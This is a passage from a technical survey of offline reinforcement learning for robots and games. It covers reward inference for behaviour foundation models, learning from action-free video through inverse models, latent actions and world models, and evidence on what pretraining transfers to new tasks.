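Longer vectors should let an agent represent more rewards. Tu and colleagues tested this by training HILP on the medium maze with vectors of different lengths, keeping the number of reward samples fixed. The table gives success rates in per cent.

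| Length of z | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Their method | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

Least squares got much worse with long vectors, so some of the failures come from how the agent chooses z. If only 10 states in 1,000 carry a reward of 1, predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of just 0.01, although it misses the goal completely. Tu and colleagues prove that the return lost is at most

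(difference in visits) × (largest error in the reward)

where the first factor compares the chosen policy's successor measure with the best policy's. An inaccurate reward does no harm if the agent still goes to the right places. Their method therefore starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts z to push the predicted rewards of good states above those of bad ones. This takes about a second and leaves the networks unchanged. It raised the OGBench average from 40.8% to 44.8% for forward-backward representations and from 32.6% to 45.3% for TD-JEPA. The earlier gap between the two was therefore due at least partly to least squares.

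Some tasks cannot be expressed as maximizing a sum of rewards. In an example from Bagatella and colleagues, there is a single state with two actions, and the aim is to use both equally often. No fixed rewards for the two actions make an even split strictly better than always choosing one of them, and a standard forward-backward agent may learn only the policies that always choose the same action. Their version adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, so the policy is nearly random when z is near zero and more decisive when z is longer. In theory, some z then gives a policy as close as desired to the best one for any smooth objective that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. But finding that z requires a search, because the simple average in step 3 works only for ordinary rewards.

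### Finding the reward by acting

Computing z requires no further training, but it does require rewards. The standard procedure uses about 50,000 states with known rewards. In a simulator these take almost no time to obtain, but a person who needed five seconds to judge each camera image would take about 70 hours.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the agent learn the reward by acting. After each step, the agent uses the rewards received so far to update its estimate of z and the range of other values that those rewards do not rule out. It then follows the policy with the highest predicted return under any z in that range. If the prediction was too high, the rewards that follow narrow the range.

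Rupf and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, the agent matched the policy that the standard procedure finds with 50,000 labelled states. They also prove that, for a slower version that changes z only between episodes, the total return lost over n episodes grows roughly like d√n, so the average loss per episode shrinks. The proof assumes perfectly trained networks and a reward that the features can represent, up to random noise.

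Online interaction does not always give a better z. Tu and colleagues tested two other online methods on OGBench, where only reaching the goal earns a reward, with 20 online episodes per task. Averaged over five kinds of features, their success rates were 20.8% and 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for least squares on labelled states, which used no online episodes.

Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use a similar optimistic rule in a 9×9 grid, where the agent found the best policy after 100 to 150 noisy rewards. Recording the reward of each of the 81 squares would have taken fewer samples. The agent explores only the differences that its features can express, and it ignored distant corners when the features did not distinguish between squares in a region. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot proceed if the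 features do not encode the reward. With the two-number vectors in the earlier example, the delivery robot would give both exits the same score however often it visited the Customer and the Workshop.

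## Learning from video without recorded actions

Most of the methods described so far need recorded actions, which video lacks. BFM-Zero's agent made up for missing motor commands by practising in simulation. An agent that cannot practise can infer the missing actions or learn a code that stands in for them. It can also learn from the video how the world changes and add the actions later. All these approaches still need some data with real actions.

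### Inferring the missing actions

People have posted huge amounts of video of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The videos show the screen but not the player's keypresses and mouse movements. To recover these, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their inputs (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022). They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. The model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy.

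Working out an action after seeing its result is much easier than predicting it. If a ceiling camera shows the delivery robot at the Junction and then in the Customer exit, its turn is obvious. Predicting the turn from the first frame requires knowing where the robot was going. In Minecraft, the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone.

The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of video from the web and kept the 70,000 hours that showed the standard game without logos or other overlays. They used the inverse model to label these with actions, then trained a large network on the result by behavioural cloning. The network could chop down trees and sometimes make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

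Reinforcement learning in the game then greatly improved the agent. The researchers rewarded it for each item it obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe and gave it ten minutes per episode.

| Starting point | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | Almost no reward |
| Clone of the web video | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but could not smelt iron |
| The same clone, trained further on videos of the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

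People with the same goal and time limit got these three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The agent practised for roughly 200,000 hours of play, about three times as much as the video. It therefore still needed practice after cloning from video, but practice without cloning achieved almost nothing. The agent also needed a penalty for departing from the clone, because otherwise it forgot skills it would need later before it had a chance to use them.

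Baker and colleagues estimated that enough labelled data would cost only about $2,000. In a smaller test, labelling more than 100 hours of play brought little or no further benefit. But everyone in the videos used the same kind of keyboard and mouse controls as the agent. A person cooking on camera uses no robot controls, so the video contains no motor commands to recover.

### Learning a code for the change between frames

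A latent action is a learned code for the change between two video frames, which takes the place of the missing action. LAPO (Latent Action Policies), a method from 2023, learns such codes without any labels. As Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, explain, it trains two networks together:

z = f(o, o′)

ô′ = g(o, z)

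The first network takes two consecutive frames, o and o′, and compresses them into a code z. The second uses o and z to produce ô′, a reconstruction of o′, and training minimises the error ‖ô′ − o′‖². Because z is too small to hold a whole picture, it has to encode what changed between the frames. In the ceiling camera's video, a turn towards the Customer might get one code and a turn towards the Store room another.

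A policy then learns to predict the code from the current frame alone, which is behavioural cloning with codes instead of actions. Finally, a small decoder learns from a few labelled trajectories to translate the codes into commands.

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applies the idea to robots with a method called LAPA. It trains a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to predict the code from an image and an instruction. Engineers then replace the output layer with one for real robot actions and fine-tune the model on a smaller labelled dataset. *From Video to Control* (2026) points out that the robot therefore doesn't use the codes directly when it runs. According to Nikulin and colleagues, LAPA pretrained only on videos of people outperformed OpenVLA, a robot policy pretrained with recorded robot actions. Genie (2024) uses latent actions as the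 controls for an interactive world it generates.

More recent versions score highly on standard tests. *ReLAP* (Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues, 2026) learned codes from 11 million short clips of people and robots. It applied four codes in a row, so that errors in later predictions could correct the earlier codes. The resulting policy succeeded in 97.9% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and in 70.0% when the test conditions changed. The policy had also trained on about 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations with recorded actions, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much the video contributed.

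### A still hand in front of a moving crowd

Nothing in LAPO's training refers to an agent. The resulting problem follows from four premises:

1. The model sees only frames, with no information about what caused a change.
2. Training favours whichever code best predicts the next frame.
3. The code is small, so it records the changes that would otherwise cause the most error.
4. In most video, much of what changes has nothing to do with the agent.

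The code therefore captures the agent's action only if little else changes, or if the other changes are predictable from the current frame.

If a person holds one hand still while a crowd moves behind it, the correct action in every frame is to do nothing. The second network can predict the hand without the code, so the code describes the crowd. A policy trained on these codes learns to predict the crowd's movements.

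Now suppose the hand moves slightly. Failing to predict the hand adds 10 to the squared error, and failing to predict the crowd adds 200. If the code has room for only one of these movements, training selects the crowd's because that leaves the smaller error. More video of the same kind does not change this. A larger code could record both movements, but nothing would indicate which part belonged to the hand. The policy therefore learns to predict the wrong thing, unlike in causal confusion, where a clone predicts the right actions from the wrong cue.

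Removing the crowd does not always solve the problem. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) concludes that video alone cannot generally identify the action. An action causes a physical change, which then changes the image, and neither cause can generally be inferred from its effect. A cup looks larger if the hand brings it closer, but also if the camera moves towards it. A door may open because someone pushed it or because of the wind. The paper's method learns a vocabulary of local movements from video, then uses 32 labelled trajectories to connect it to real actions.

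### How far the repairs go

Nikulin and colleagues tested LAPO on four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. They recorded 5,000 trajectories for each, with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing colours. At most 2.5% of the data had real action labels. A score of 1 meant matching a policy cloned from data with every action labelled.

LAPO did worse than a clone trained only on the few labelled trajectories. The researchers then enlarged the codes from 128 numbers to 8,192 and made the model predict compact features instead of pixels, among other changes. The true actions became eight times easier to read from the codes, by one measure, but the policy's performance only doubled. The larger codes also described the background, which the policy had to learn to predict as well.

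The same labels helped much more when the researchers also used them to train the codes to predict the labelled actions, rather than using them only for the decoder. This improved performance about fourfold, to 0.44. The researchers had tuned the latent-action methods against the true actions for the whole dataset, which a real project would not have, so practical results may be worse.

In a harder test, the video showed three of the bodies and the labelled trajectories came from the fourth. Even the improved method did no better than behaviour cloning trained from scratch on those trajectories. This suggests that robots may also struggle to learn from videos of people, whose bodies differ from theirs.

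In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain the failure with a simplified linear model. The second network receives only the earlier frame and the code, so information about any unpredictable change in the background has to come from the code. They prove that if the background varies enough, every code that minimises the prediction error includes information about these changes.

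Another test of LAPA used video of two different robots making the same movements. The first network received a frame of robot A followed by a frame of robot B, and the second network applied the resulting code to the frame of robot A. The output looked like robot B. A code for the movement alone would have produced robot A in its next position, so the code had carried information about how the future frame looked.

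The researchers then retrained LAPA's latent-action model on real robot video with three different fixes. In the table, an error of 1 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average movement.

| Training | Error in recovering the arm's movement | Reproduces the swapped robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 | Yes |
| Take the code from one version of a scene and predict another | 0.36 | No |
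| Predict features from a pretrained vision network | 0.32 | No |
| Also predict the recorded actions | 0.12 | No |

All three repairs stopped the code from copying the future frame, but only action labels made it a good record of the movement. The errors cover only changes in the arm's position. No version predicted the arm's rotation or the opening of its gripper better than guessing the average, though the training dataset was small. In a simulated running task with distractions, the repairs raised the normalised return from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, which is still poor. According to *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), some newer methods, including UniVLA, already predict features instead of pixels.

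Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, use an outline of the agent instead of action labels. In their method, MaskLAM, someone marks the agent with a box in the first frame, and an existing image-segmentation model follows its outline through the video. Only errors inside the outline count:

loss = Σ M(ô′ − o′)² / Σ M

M is 1 for the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere. If M covered only the hand, the crowd would no longer affect the loss, so describing the crowd in the code would not lower the loss.

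The table gives performance as a percentage of the expert's, first on clean video and then with distractions.

| Method | Four walking and running tasks | Ten robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24 → 8 | 85 → 64 |
| MaskLAM | 49 → 36 | 83 → 83 |
| Codes trained with action labels | 61 → 57 | 73 → 78 |

On the robot-arm tasks, using the outline removed the effect of the distractions. On the walking and running tasks, codes trained with labels still led to much better performance, although MaskLAM's codes matched the true actions about as closely. Fechner and colleagues suspect that codes trained with labels work better once the policy drifts into unfamiliar states.

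MaskLAM still needs labelled actions for its decoder, but on the robot-arm tasks about 2,000 labels were enough to get close to its best performance. The researchers added all the distractions artificially, so it is unclear how well the method works on ordinary video. An outline also doesn't show why the agent moved, for example when an escalator carries a standing commuter across the frame.

### Learning how the world changes

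A world model can avoid the identification problem because it doesn't need to separate the changes the agent caused from the others. It can learn how both hands and crowds move from video, then learn the effects of the agent's own actions from a smaller labelled set.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe, trains in three stages:

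1. A world model learns to predict the next frames of a video. It receives the recorded actions where they exist and a placeholder where they don't.
2. The network also learns to copy the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on trajectories that the world model generates. A penalty keeps the policy close to the clone, whereas MOPO penalises uncertain predictions.

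In its main test, Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play without practising in the game. Over 1,000 episodes of an hour each, it obtained diamonds in 0.7% and an iron pickaxe in 29%. A behavioural clone built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, got the iron pickaxe in 11%. The version of OpenAI's agent that had not practised in the game seldom got beyond wooden sticks.

All 2,541 hours had recorded actions, so the agent's success in collecting diamonds is not evidence that an agent can learn from unlabelled video. Hafner and colleagues also say they used a hundredth of the data behind OpenAI's agent. They count all 270,000 hours collected from the web, but Baker and colleagues kept only 70,000, so the ratio is closer to one in thirty.

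In a separate experiment, the model trained on all the video but received actions for only part of it. With 10 hours of actions, it achieved 53% of the improvement from a full set of actions on one measure of image quality and 75% on another. With 100 hours, these figures rose to 85% and 100%. When the actions came only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement in two other worlds with very different scenery.

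These results suggest that a world model can learn most of what it needs from video without actions. But the predictions covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, while a person needs about 24,000 actions to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues did not report training an agent inside a model trained with fewer action labels, so it is unknown whether such an agent could find diamonds.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) takes a similar approach with physical robots. The model first learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting compact features instead of pixels. A second version, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learned how a robot's actions change those features from under 62 hours of robot recordings. The paper calls these recordings "unlabeled", but they must include the robot's actions, because the model could not learn the actions' effects without them.

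V-JEPA 2-AC plans by predicting the results of candidate actions and choosing the actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. With no further training, it picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two laboratories. Compared with the Minecraft experiment, this is stronger evidence that a small amount of action data can be enough for control, though only for short tasks whose goal can be shown in a picture.

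### From human hands to robot arms

If a person's hands can be tracked accurately on video, the hand movements can serve as the actions. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested this at the robotics company Physical Intelligence in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They recorded 14 hours of household tasks done by people who wore cameras on their heads and wrists. Software reconstructed each hand's position in three dimensions, and the researchers treated the hand's path as that of a robot's gripper.

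They then fine-tuned π0.5, a robot policy that takes images and instructions, on an equal mixture of human and robot data. Each test involved something that appeared only in the human data.

| Task | Shown only by people | Robot data only, % | With human data, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32 | 71 |
| Tidy a dresser | A new home | 25 | 50 |
| Clear a table | New objects | 53 | 63 |
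| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting by colour | 57 | 78 |

Human data worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot for the dresser and the eggs, but robot data was clearly better for clearing the table.

The benefit of human data depended on how varied the policy's pretraining was. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with policies pretrained on different fractions of the range of tasks and places in their robot data. Adding human data did not help at 0% or 25%, but it helped substantially at 75% and 100%, and adding data from other types of robot increased the benefit. More varied robot data enabled the robot to learn egg sorting from people, although the robot could not learn to sort eggs from that data alone.

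This finding concerns the scale of robot data with recorded actions. The amount of human video stayed the same, so the study doesn't show that more video would help. The larger fractions probably also contained more data, so it's hard to separate the effects of variety and quantity. The people in these recordings repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view, which people in internet videos rarely do.

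### What a camera does not record

Video mostly doesn't show how much force a person is using. A hand may look the same whether it holds a cup loosely or tightly, and a person pushing a locked door may look like someone leaning on it. Kareer and colleagues could not even reliably estimate how far a person's hand was open while it handled an object, so their robot learned to use its gripper from robot data alone.

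Even if an inverse model recovers every action, the data still lacks the demonstrators' intentions. OpenAI's clone imitated Minecraft players, but users could not give it a task. When the researchers added spoken commentary from some videos as an input, they could steer the clone only weakly. Kareer and colleagues instead had people write descriptions of each step in their recordings.

Video also shows only what happened after the action someone took. Even with perfect action labels, it would be an ordinary log with the same gaps in coverage.

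## What pretraining carries over to new tasks

Pretraining means training a network on one set of data before adapting it to a task that has little or no data. For example, a delivery robot that starts work in a building nobody has recorded depends on what it learned from earlier logs. Sergey Levine claims that this can include real knowledge of how the world works.

### Levine's argument

Levine (2021), in *Understanding the World Through Action*, argues in four steps:

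1. Large models trained on large, varied datasets tend to beat systems built on hand-written rules. Anything that needs human effort, such as labelling, eventually limits how much data a model can use.
2. A model is useful because its output helps someone or something make decisions that affect the world. Training should therefore favour whatever helps an agent to affect the world.
3. To bring about many different outcomes, an agent must know how its actions change its surroundings over a long horizon. Training it to reach every state it can will therefore give it causal knowledge, without anyone choosing a task.
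4. Offline reinforcement learning can pursue this objective with data from any source, so a log of ordinary work will do.

He imagines a household robot that practises producing new outcomes in its spare time. With offline learning, it could practise using records of the chores it has already done.

The second step does not show that training must involve decisions. Language models learn to predict words, yet people use them to make decisions. Levine accepts that such objectives can work well up to a point, but people have to design them for each field.

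The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is plausible for an agent that can bring about many outcomes. But an offline agent can satisfy its training objective without that ability, as when Q-learning matched every row of the delivery log and still sent the robot to the closed ramp.

Levine concedes that goal states cannot express every reward, that offline agents must judge actions that don't appear in their data, and that offline algorithms are unstable and hard to tune without a validation set. He also expects agents to need some online practice to perform at their best.

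He thinks learning a model of the environment would probably work too. He prefers goal-reaching because it trains the agent directly on long-term outcomes, whereas a model is trained only to predict accurately.

### Four explanations for a faster start

Suppose the delivery robot learns its routes in the second building faster than an untrained robot would. At least four things could explain this, and each requires a different control experiment.

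| What carried over | Example | Control experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are easier to train | The network adjusts faster than one with random weights, but contains no knowledge of buildings | Pretrain the same network on meaningless data |
| Perceptual features | The robot recognises doors in a camera image | Pretrain on the same images without actions or rewards |
| Knowledge of dynamics | It can predict how far it will roll after braking | Pretrain on real transitions without rewards, then on transitions from an invented environment |
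| Knowledge of which actions are good | It slows down before a door that may open | Pretrain on the same transitions with correct and with shuffled rewards |

Levine's argument needs the last two. Many studies compare a pretrained network only with an untrained one, which cannot separate the four.

### Gains from Wikipedia and from random symbols

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a transformer the size of Decision Transformer to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it on nine walking and running datasets that contain no text. It averaged 78.3, compared with 74.7 for Decision Transformer without pretraining. On one dataset, training took 43 minutes instead of more than three hours. GPT-2, a much larger language model, reached 80.1 after the same fine-tuning. A similar model pretrained on image pixels scored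 only 3.7, so pretraining on the wrong kind of data can make a policy much worse.

Reid and colleagues foresaw everyone starting offline reinforcement learning from a language model. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether the pretraining data had to be language. The researchers replaced Wikipedia with sequences of 100 symbols and randomly chose how likely each symbol was to follow another. The table gives average scores on 12 walking and running datasets, with 20 training runs on each.

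| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Random symbols, each depending on the previous one | 73.6 |
| Random symbols, each depending on the previous two | 73.0 |
| Random symbols, each depending on the previous five | 71.8 |

Pretraining on the simplest sequences worked best and took about 3% of the computation that pretraining on Wikipedia did. Adding longer dependencies, which make the sequences a little more like language, brought no further gain. Even pretraining on symbols drawn independently, which contain no pattern to learn, worked at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia. Wikipedia pretraining therefore probably helped on these tasks by producing weights that were easier to train.

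In the same study, CQL, which does not use a transformer, also performed better when its network was pretrained to predict the next state in a randomly generated environment. A gain from predicting next states is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned real dynamics.

Language pretraining may still help robots in other ways. These walking and running tasks had no instructions to follow and no images to interpret.

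### Forty Atari games

*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) bears more directly on Levine's claim because its pretraining data record decisions and their rewards. The researchers trained one network on 40 Atari games. For each game, they used the first fifth of the experience that another agent had gathered while learning to play. The play recorded in the resulting 400 million transitions averages 51% of human performance.

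Scaled Q-learning is CQL with a larger image network that predicts a distribution of returns instead of their average and rescales its features to a fixed length. Scaled Q-learning reached 77.8% of human performance on the training games, while a Decision Transformer with more than twice as many parameters reached 30.6%. When the log also included the logged agent's later, better play, the scores were much closer, at 114.1% and 111.8%. Value learning helped more with the poorer data, as earlier sections would suggest.

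Larger networks also performed better. This is progress on what Seohong Park calls the width axis, since the agent learned more games rather than longer tasks.

The researchers then adapted the network to five new games, using 1% of the usual data for each. They kept the part that processes images and gave the later layers random weights. The adapted network performed 45% better than the same network trained from scratch on the same data.

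The researchers discarded the later layers, so the network no longer directly estimated any action's value. The gain must have come from its visual features or from weights that were easier to train. To test the effect of perception alone, they also pretrained an image network to fill in hidden parts of Atari screens, without actions or rewards. This network did much worse on the new games.

That comparison favours Levine, because it suggests that learning to estimate returns produces more useful features than learning to reconstruct images. But the image-only network had a different architecture, and the researchers froze its weights during fine-tuning. They also did not test their own network after pretraining it on meaningless data, so part of the 45% may not depend on the Atari data.

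Pretraining also sped up online learning on new versions of three familiar games, such as Breakout with hidden bricks. But in a preliminary attempt at an entirely new game, online learning worked poorly with every pretrained network. The researchers suspect that their agents had not learned to explore, a skill that offline fine-tuning does not require. The main results come from one training run per method because the experiments were expensive.

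### Predicting what an action does

Park, Park and Lee (2025), in *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether knowledge of dynamics makes values easier to learn. They trained the lower layers of a Q-network to predict the next state, then added a new output layer and ran standard offline algorithms on the same data. The table gives average scores on 15 walking and running datasets.

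| Algorithm | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 51 | 76 |
| IQL | 69 | 75 |
| TD3+BC | 66 | 77 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 139.5% across these and a fourth algorithm. That figure is the new score as a percentage of the old one, so the gain is about 40%. Much of CQL's gain may come from a weak starting point. Without pretraining, CQL averages 48 in this paper on the nine datasets that Kostrikov and colleagues also used, whereas they reported 78. The gains for IQL and TD3+BC are smaller but more convincing.

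Pretrained TD3+BC did better with a tenth of the data than ordinary TD3+BC did with all of it. The researchers drew that tenth at random from the whole log, so it still covered much the same states. They got a similar result from the earliest tenth of several exploration logs.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining makes the network's features vary in more independent ways, which leaves less error when a final layer combines them into values. Pretraining on an invented environment could have the same effect, but the experiments did not include that control. They also used the same dataset for both stages, so they did not test transfer to another task.

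Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, tested new tasks. They let three simulated legged robots explore without a task and trained an inverse dynamics model for each robot. The robots then learned nine tasks by practice, including climbing and jumping, with each robot's model built into both the policy and the value estimate.

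The pretrained network needed 36.2% fewer training rounds to reach a set level of performance than the same network starting from random weights, and its final performance was 4.3% better. Part of this gain made up for the new design's slower learning. The new design has about four times as many parameters as the usual one and generally learned more slowly when both started from random weights.

The amount of pretraining data also mattered. On two climbing tasks, pretraining on 7,000 or 70,000 samples was worse than starting from random weights, and pretraining on 7 million gave the best results. If any amount of pretraining made the weights easier to train, the smaller datasets should have helped too. This is the best evidence here that knowledge of dynamics carried over, at least to new tasks for the same body.

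### Sixteen robots in one dataset

Pooling data from different robots gives each robot more examples, but the actions that suit one body may not suit another. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, using 16 simulated robots, of which nine had four legs, six had two and one had six. Each robot contributed a million steps of walking to each dataset. In the most suboptimal datasets, 70% of the steps came from the early part of each robot's training.

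The table gives the average return of a single policy that controls all 16 robots. Abe and colleagues developed the grouping in the last column after seeing the problems described below.

| Data and walking direction | Cloning | IQL | IQL with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, forward | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| Expert, backward | 67.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Sample of the whole training history, forward | 49.7 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
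| Sample of the whole training history, backward | 42.9 | 51.9 | 57.6 |
| 70% suboptimal, forward | 30.5 | 36.6 | 51.2 |
| 70% suboptimal, backward | 41.4 | 38.7 | 49.6 |

IQL did better than cloning on three of the four mixed datasets and matched it on expert data. When Abe and colleagues left one robot out of pretraining and then fine-tuned the model on that robot's data, the model learned faster than one without pretraining. This held for all three robots shown, but there was no control to determine whether the speedup came from knowledge of walking or from weights that were easier to train.

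Sharing a network also made some robots perform much worse when the data was suboptimal. With expert data, training all the robots together worked as well as training them separately. On forward-walking data that was 70% suboptimal, sharing a network raised the four-legged Unitree Go2's score from 14 to 52 but lowered the humanoid Unitree G1's from 79 to 1.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, where different robots' data move the shared weights in directions that can partly cancel. They found more conflicts as they added suboptimal data or more varied robots. Robots whose updates agreed better with the others' also gained more from sharing. The correlation was 0.815, but it includes only the six robots whose return changed by more than 10.

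Their remedy is to group the robots by body structure and update the policy for one group at a time. On the two most suboptimal datasets, this raised IQL's return by 34% on average. Random groups helped little, and a simple split based mainly on the number of legs lowered performance.

Grouping also gives the policy more updates, which accounted for nearly half the gain in a check on one dataset. There, IQL scored 37.6 normally, 44.2 when given as many updates as the grouped version, and 52.0 with grouping. Cloning improved with grouping too. It averaged 53.4 across all six datasets, slightly above ordinary IQL's 52.1, so how the robots shared the network mattered at least as much as whether the agent learned values.

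### New levels of a familiar game

The new Atari games and the left-out robots each came with some data for fine-tuning. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2023) set a harder test, in which agents had to act well in new settings without any such data. It used Procgen, a set of video games that can generate endless new levels, and a simulated online shop. The agents learned from logs of some levels or shopping instructions and were then tested on others.

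Behavioural cloning did better in the new settings than offline reinforcement learning and return-conditioned policies, but all three did worse than agents that learned by playing. More varied data helped the offline methods there, but simply adding more data did not.

Cloning may have an advantage because it needs no value estimates, which extrapolation error can distort in unfamiliar states. This result does not conflict with Scaled Q-learning's, because that agent had data from each new game before it was tested.

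*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) also found that variety matters, though its agents combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Agents trained on 200 Procgen levels generalised only partly to new levels, and the performance gap between familiar and new levels narrowed as the number of training levels grew.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) instead trains the agent inside a world model and focuses on the imagined situations where it can learn the most. The agent beat leading offline reinforcement learning methods on new levels of all seven Procgen games tested. The logs therefore probably contained more transferable knowledge than those methods extracted.

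### Learning a new task without changing the weights

A pretrained agent can also adapt with its weights fixed, by using its memory of what has happened so far. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. The agent works out the task from experience, unlike in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where someone specifies the new reward.

Suppose a log contains the first few weeks of a driver's work in each of many buildings. The Customer is behind a different exit in each building, so the driver tries exits until one leads to the Customer and then keeps using it. Because the right exit changes between buildings, a model that predicts the driver's next turn has to use the earlier trips and their rewards rather than memorise an exit. In a new building, the model will try exits until it finds the Customer.

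Algorithm Distillation (Laskin and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer on the records of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The transformer learns to predict the algorithm's actions over its whole learning history, from random first attempts to nearly optimal behaviour. Because later attempts are better, predicting the next actions well means continuing the improvement. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* that this requires complete learning histories on many tasks. A related method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, needs the optimal action as a label. Few ordinary logs contain such histories or labels.

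Dong and colleagues use weighted cloning to avoid both requirements. Their policy minimises

−Σ exp(A/η) log π(a | s, D)

where D is a record of experience in the current task and η sets how selective the method is. As in IQL's weights, A is Q(s, a) − V(s), but here for the behaviour policy. The method must estimate A from only a few trajectories per task, and nobody has marked which trajectories share a task. Two further transformers therefore read the earlier steps of each trajectory and estimate Q and V, using what they have learned from all the tasks together.

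In one test, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a 10×10 grid. It trained on data for 80 goals and then searched for 20 others. The behaviour in the training data earned less than 30% of the optimal reward on average. The new method started below Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer but overtook both within 40 attempts. Plain cloning did poorly, and an ordinary online algorithm starting from scratch learned very little in that time. The new method also beat cloning and Algorithm Distillation in a robot-arm task and a running task with new targets.

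The tasks were all closely related, and every log included rewards. In the grid, Dong and colleagues also had an optimal policy choose some of the actions so that the log would contain good ones. They say near-optimal behaviour is very unlikely to emerge from random trajectories alone. The data is therefore "suboptimal" in the sense that it mixes good actions with bad ones, and the method still depends on coverage.

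In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent can learn to run experiments from a log. They trained agents to imitate an expert who first tested which things affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. In new situations, the agents used this strategy to discover and use causal links that had never appeared in the training data.

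This needs a log of someone experimenting, and an agent that is free to experiment once it is running. In a more complex environment with rich observations, the agents also relied on language explanations during training. A delivery log could include the necessary experimenting if drivers new to a building had tried every exit. The robot could then discover an open ramp in a new building, whereas a purely pessimistic agent might never look for one.

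Lampinen and colleagues used imitation, so an agent can learn a strategy for finding causes without Levine's objective of reaching many outcomes. The example of the prize and the frog seems to conflict with this, but the expert in that example already knew where the prize was and had no reason to test anything. An expert who starts without that knowledge has to act on information that the log also records, so an agent that imitates the expert can learn the same procedure.

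### More than 100,000 hours of chores

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) is a robot policy that relies on imitation at a much larger scale. People used hand-held grippers to record more than 100,000 hours of manipulation in homes, shops, factories and other places, so the recordings include movements that a robot gripper can copy. An existing vision-language model then described how the scene changed in each short clip. The policy learned to produce the recorded movement from the camera image and this description. It was then trained on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data with ordinary instructions.

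The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the full pretraining, so they measured the effect of pretraining data using up to about 20,000 hours of it. They then trained every policy on the same robot data and tested it on four household tasks, such as storing shoes, in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

| Hours of gripper data | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| 2,500 | 53 |
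| 10,000 | 69 |
| 20,000 | 75 |

The policy without gripper data had also started from a pretrained vision-language model, so general knowledge of images and language cannot explain the rise from 26% to 75%. The gripper data probably taught the policy both dynamics and good actions, since demonstrations contain both, along with features suited to a gripper's view. The first 2,500 hours of gripper data added 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 added 6.

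These figures measure completed tasks, while pretraining minimises the error in predicted movements. Both improved with more data, but not in proportion. Enlarging the model affected the prediction error less than adding data did, yet the success rate rose from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Judged by prediction error alone, the larger models might have seemed hardly worth training.

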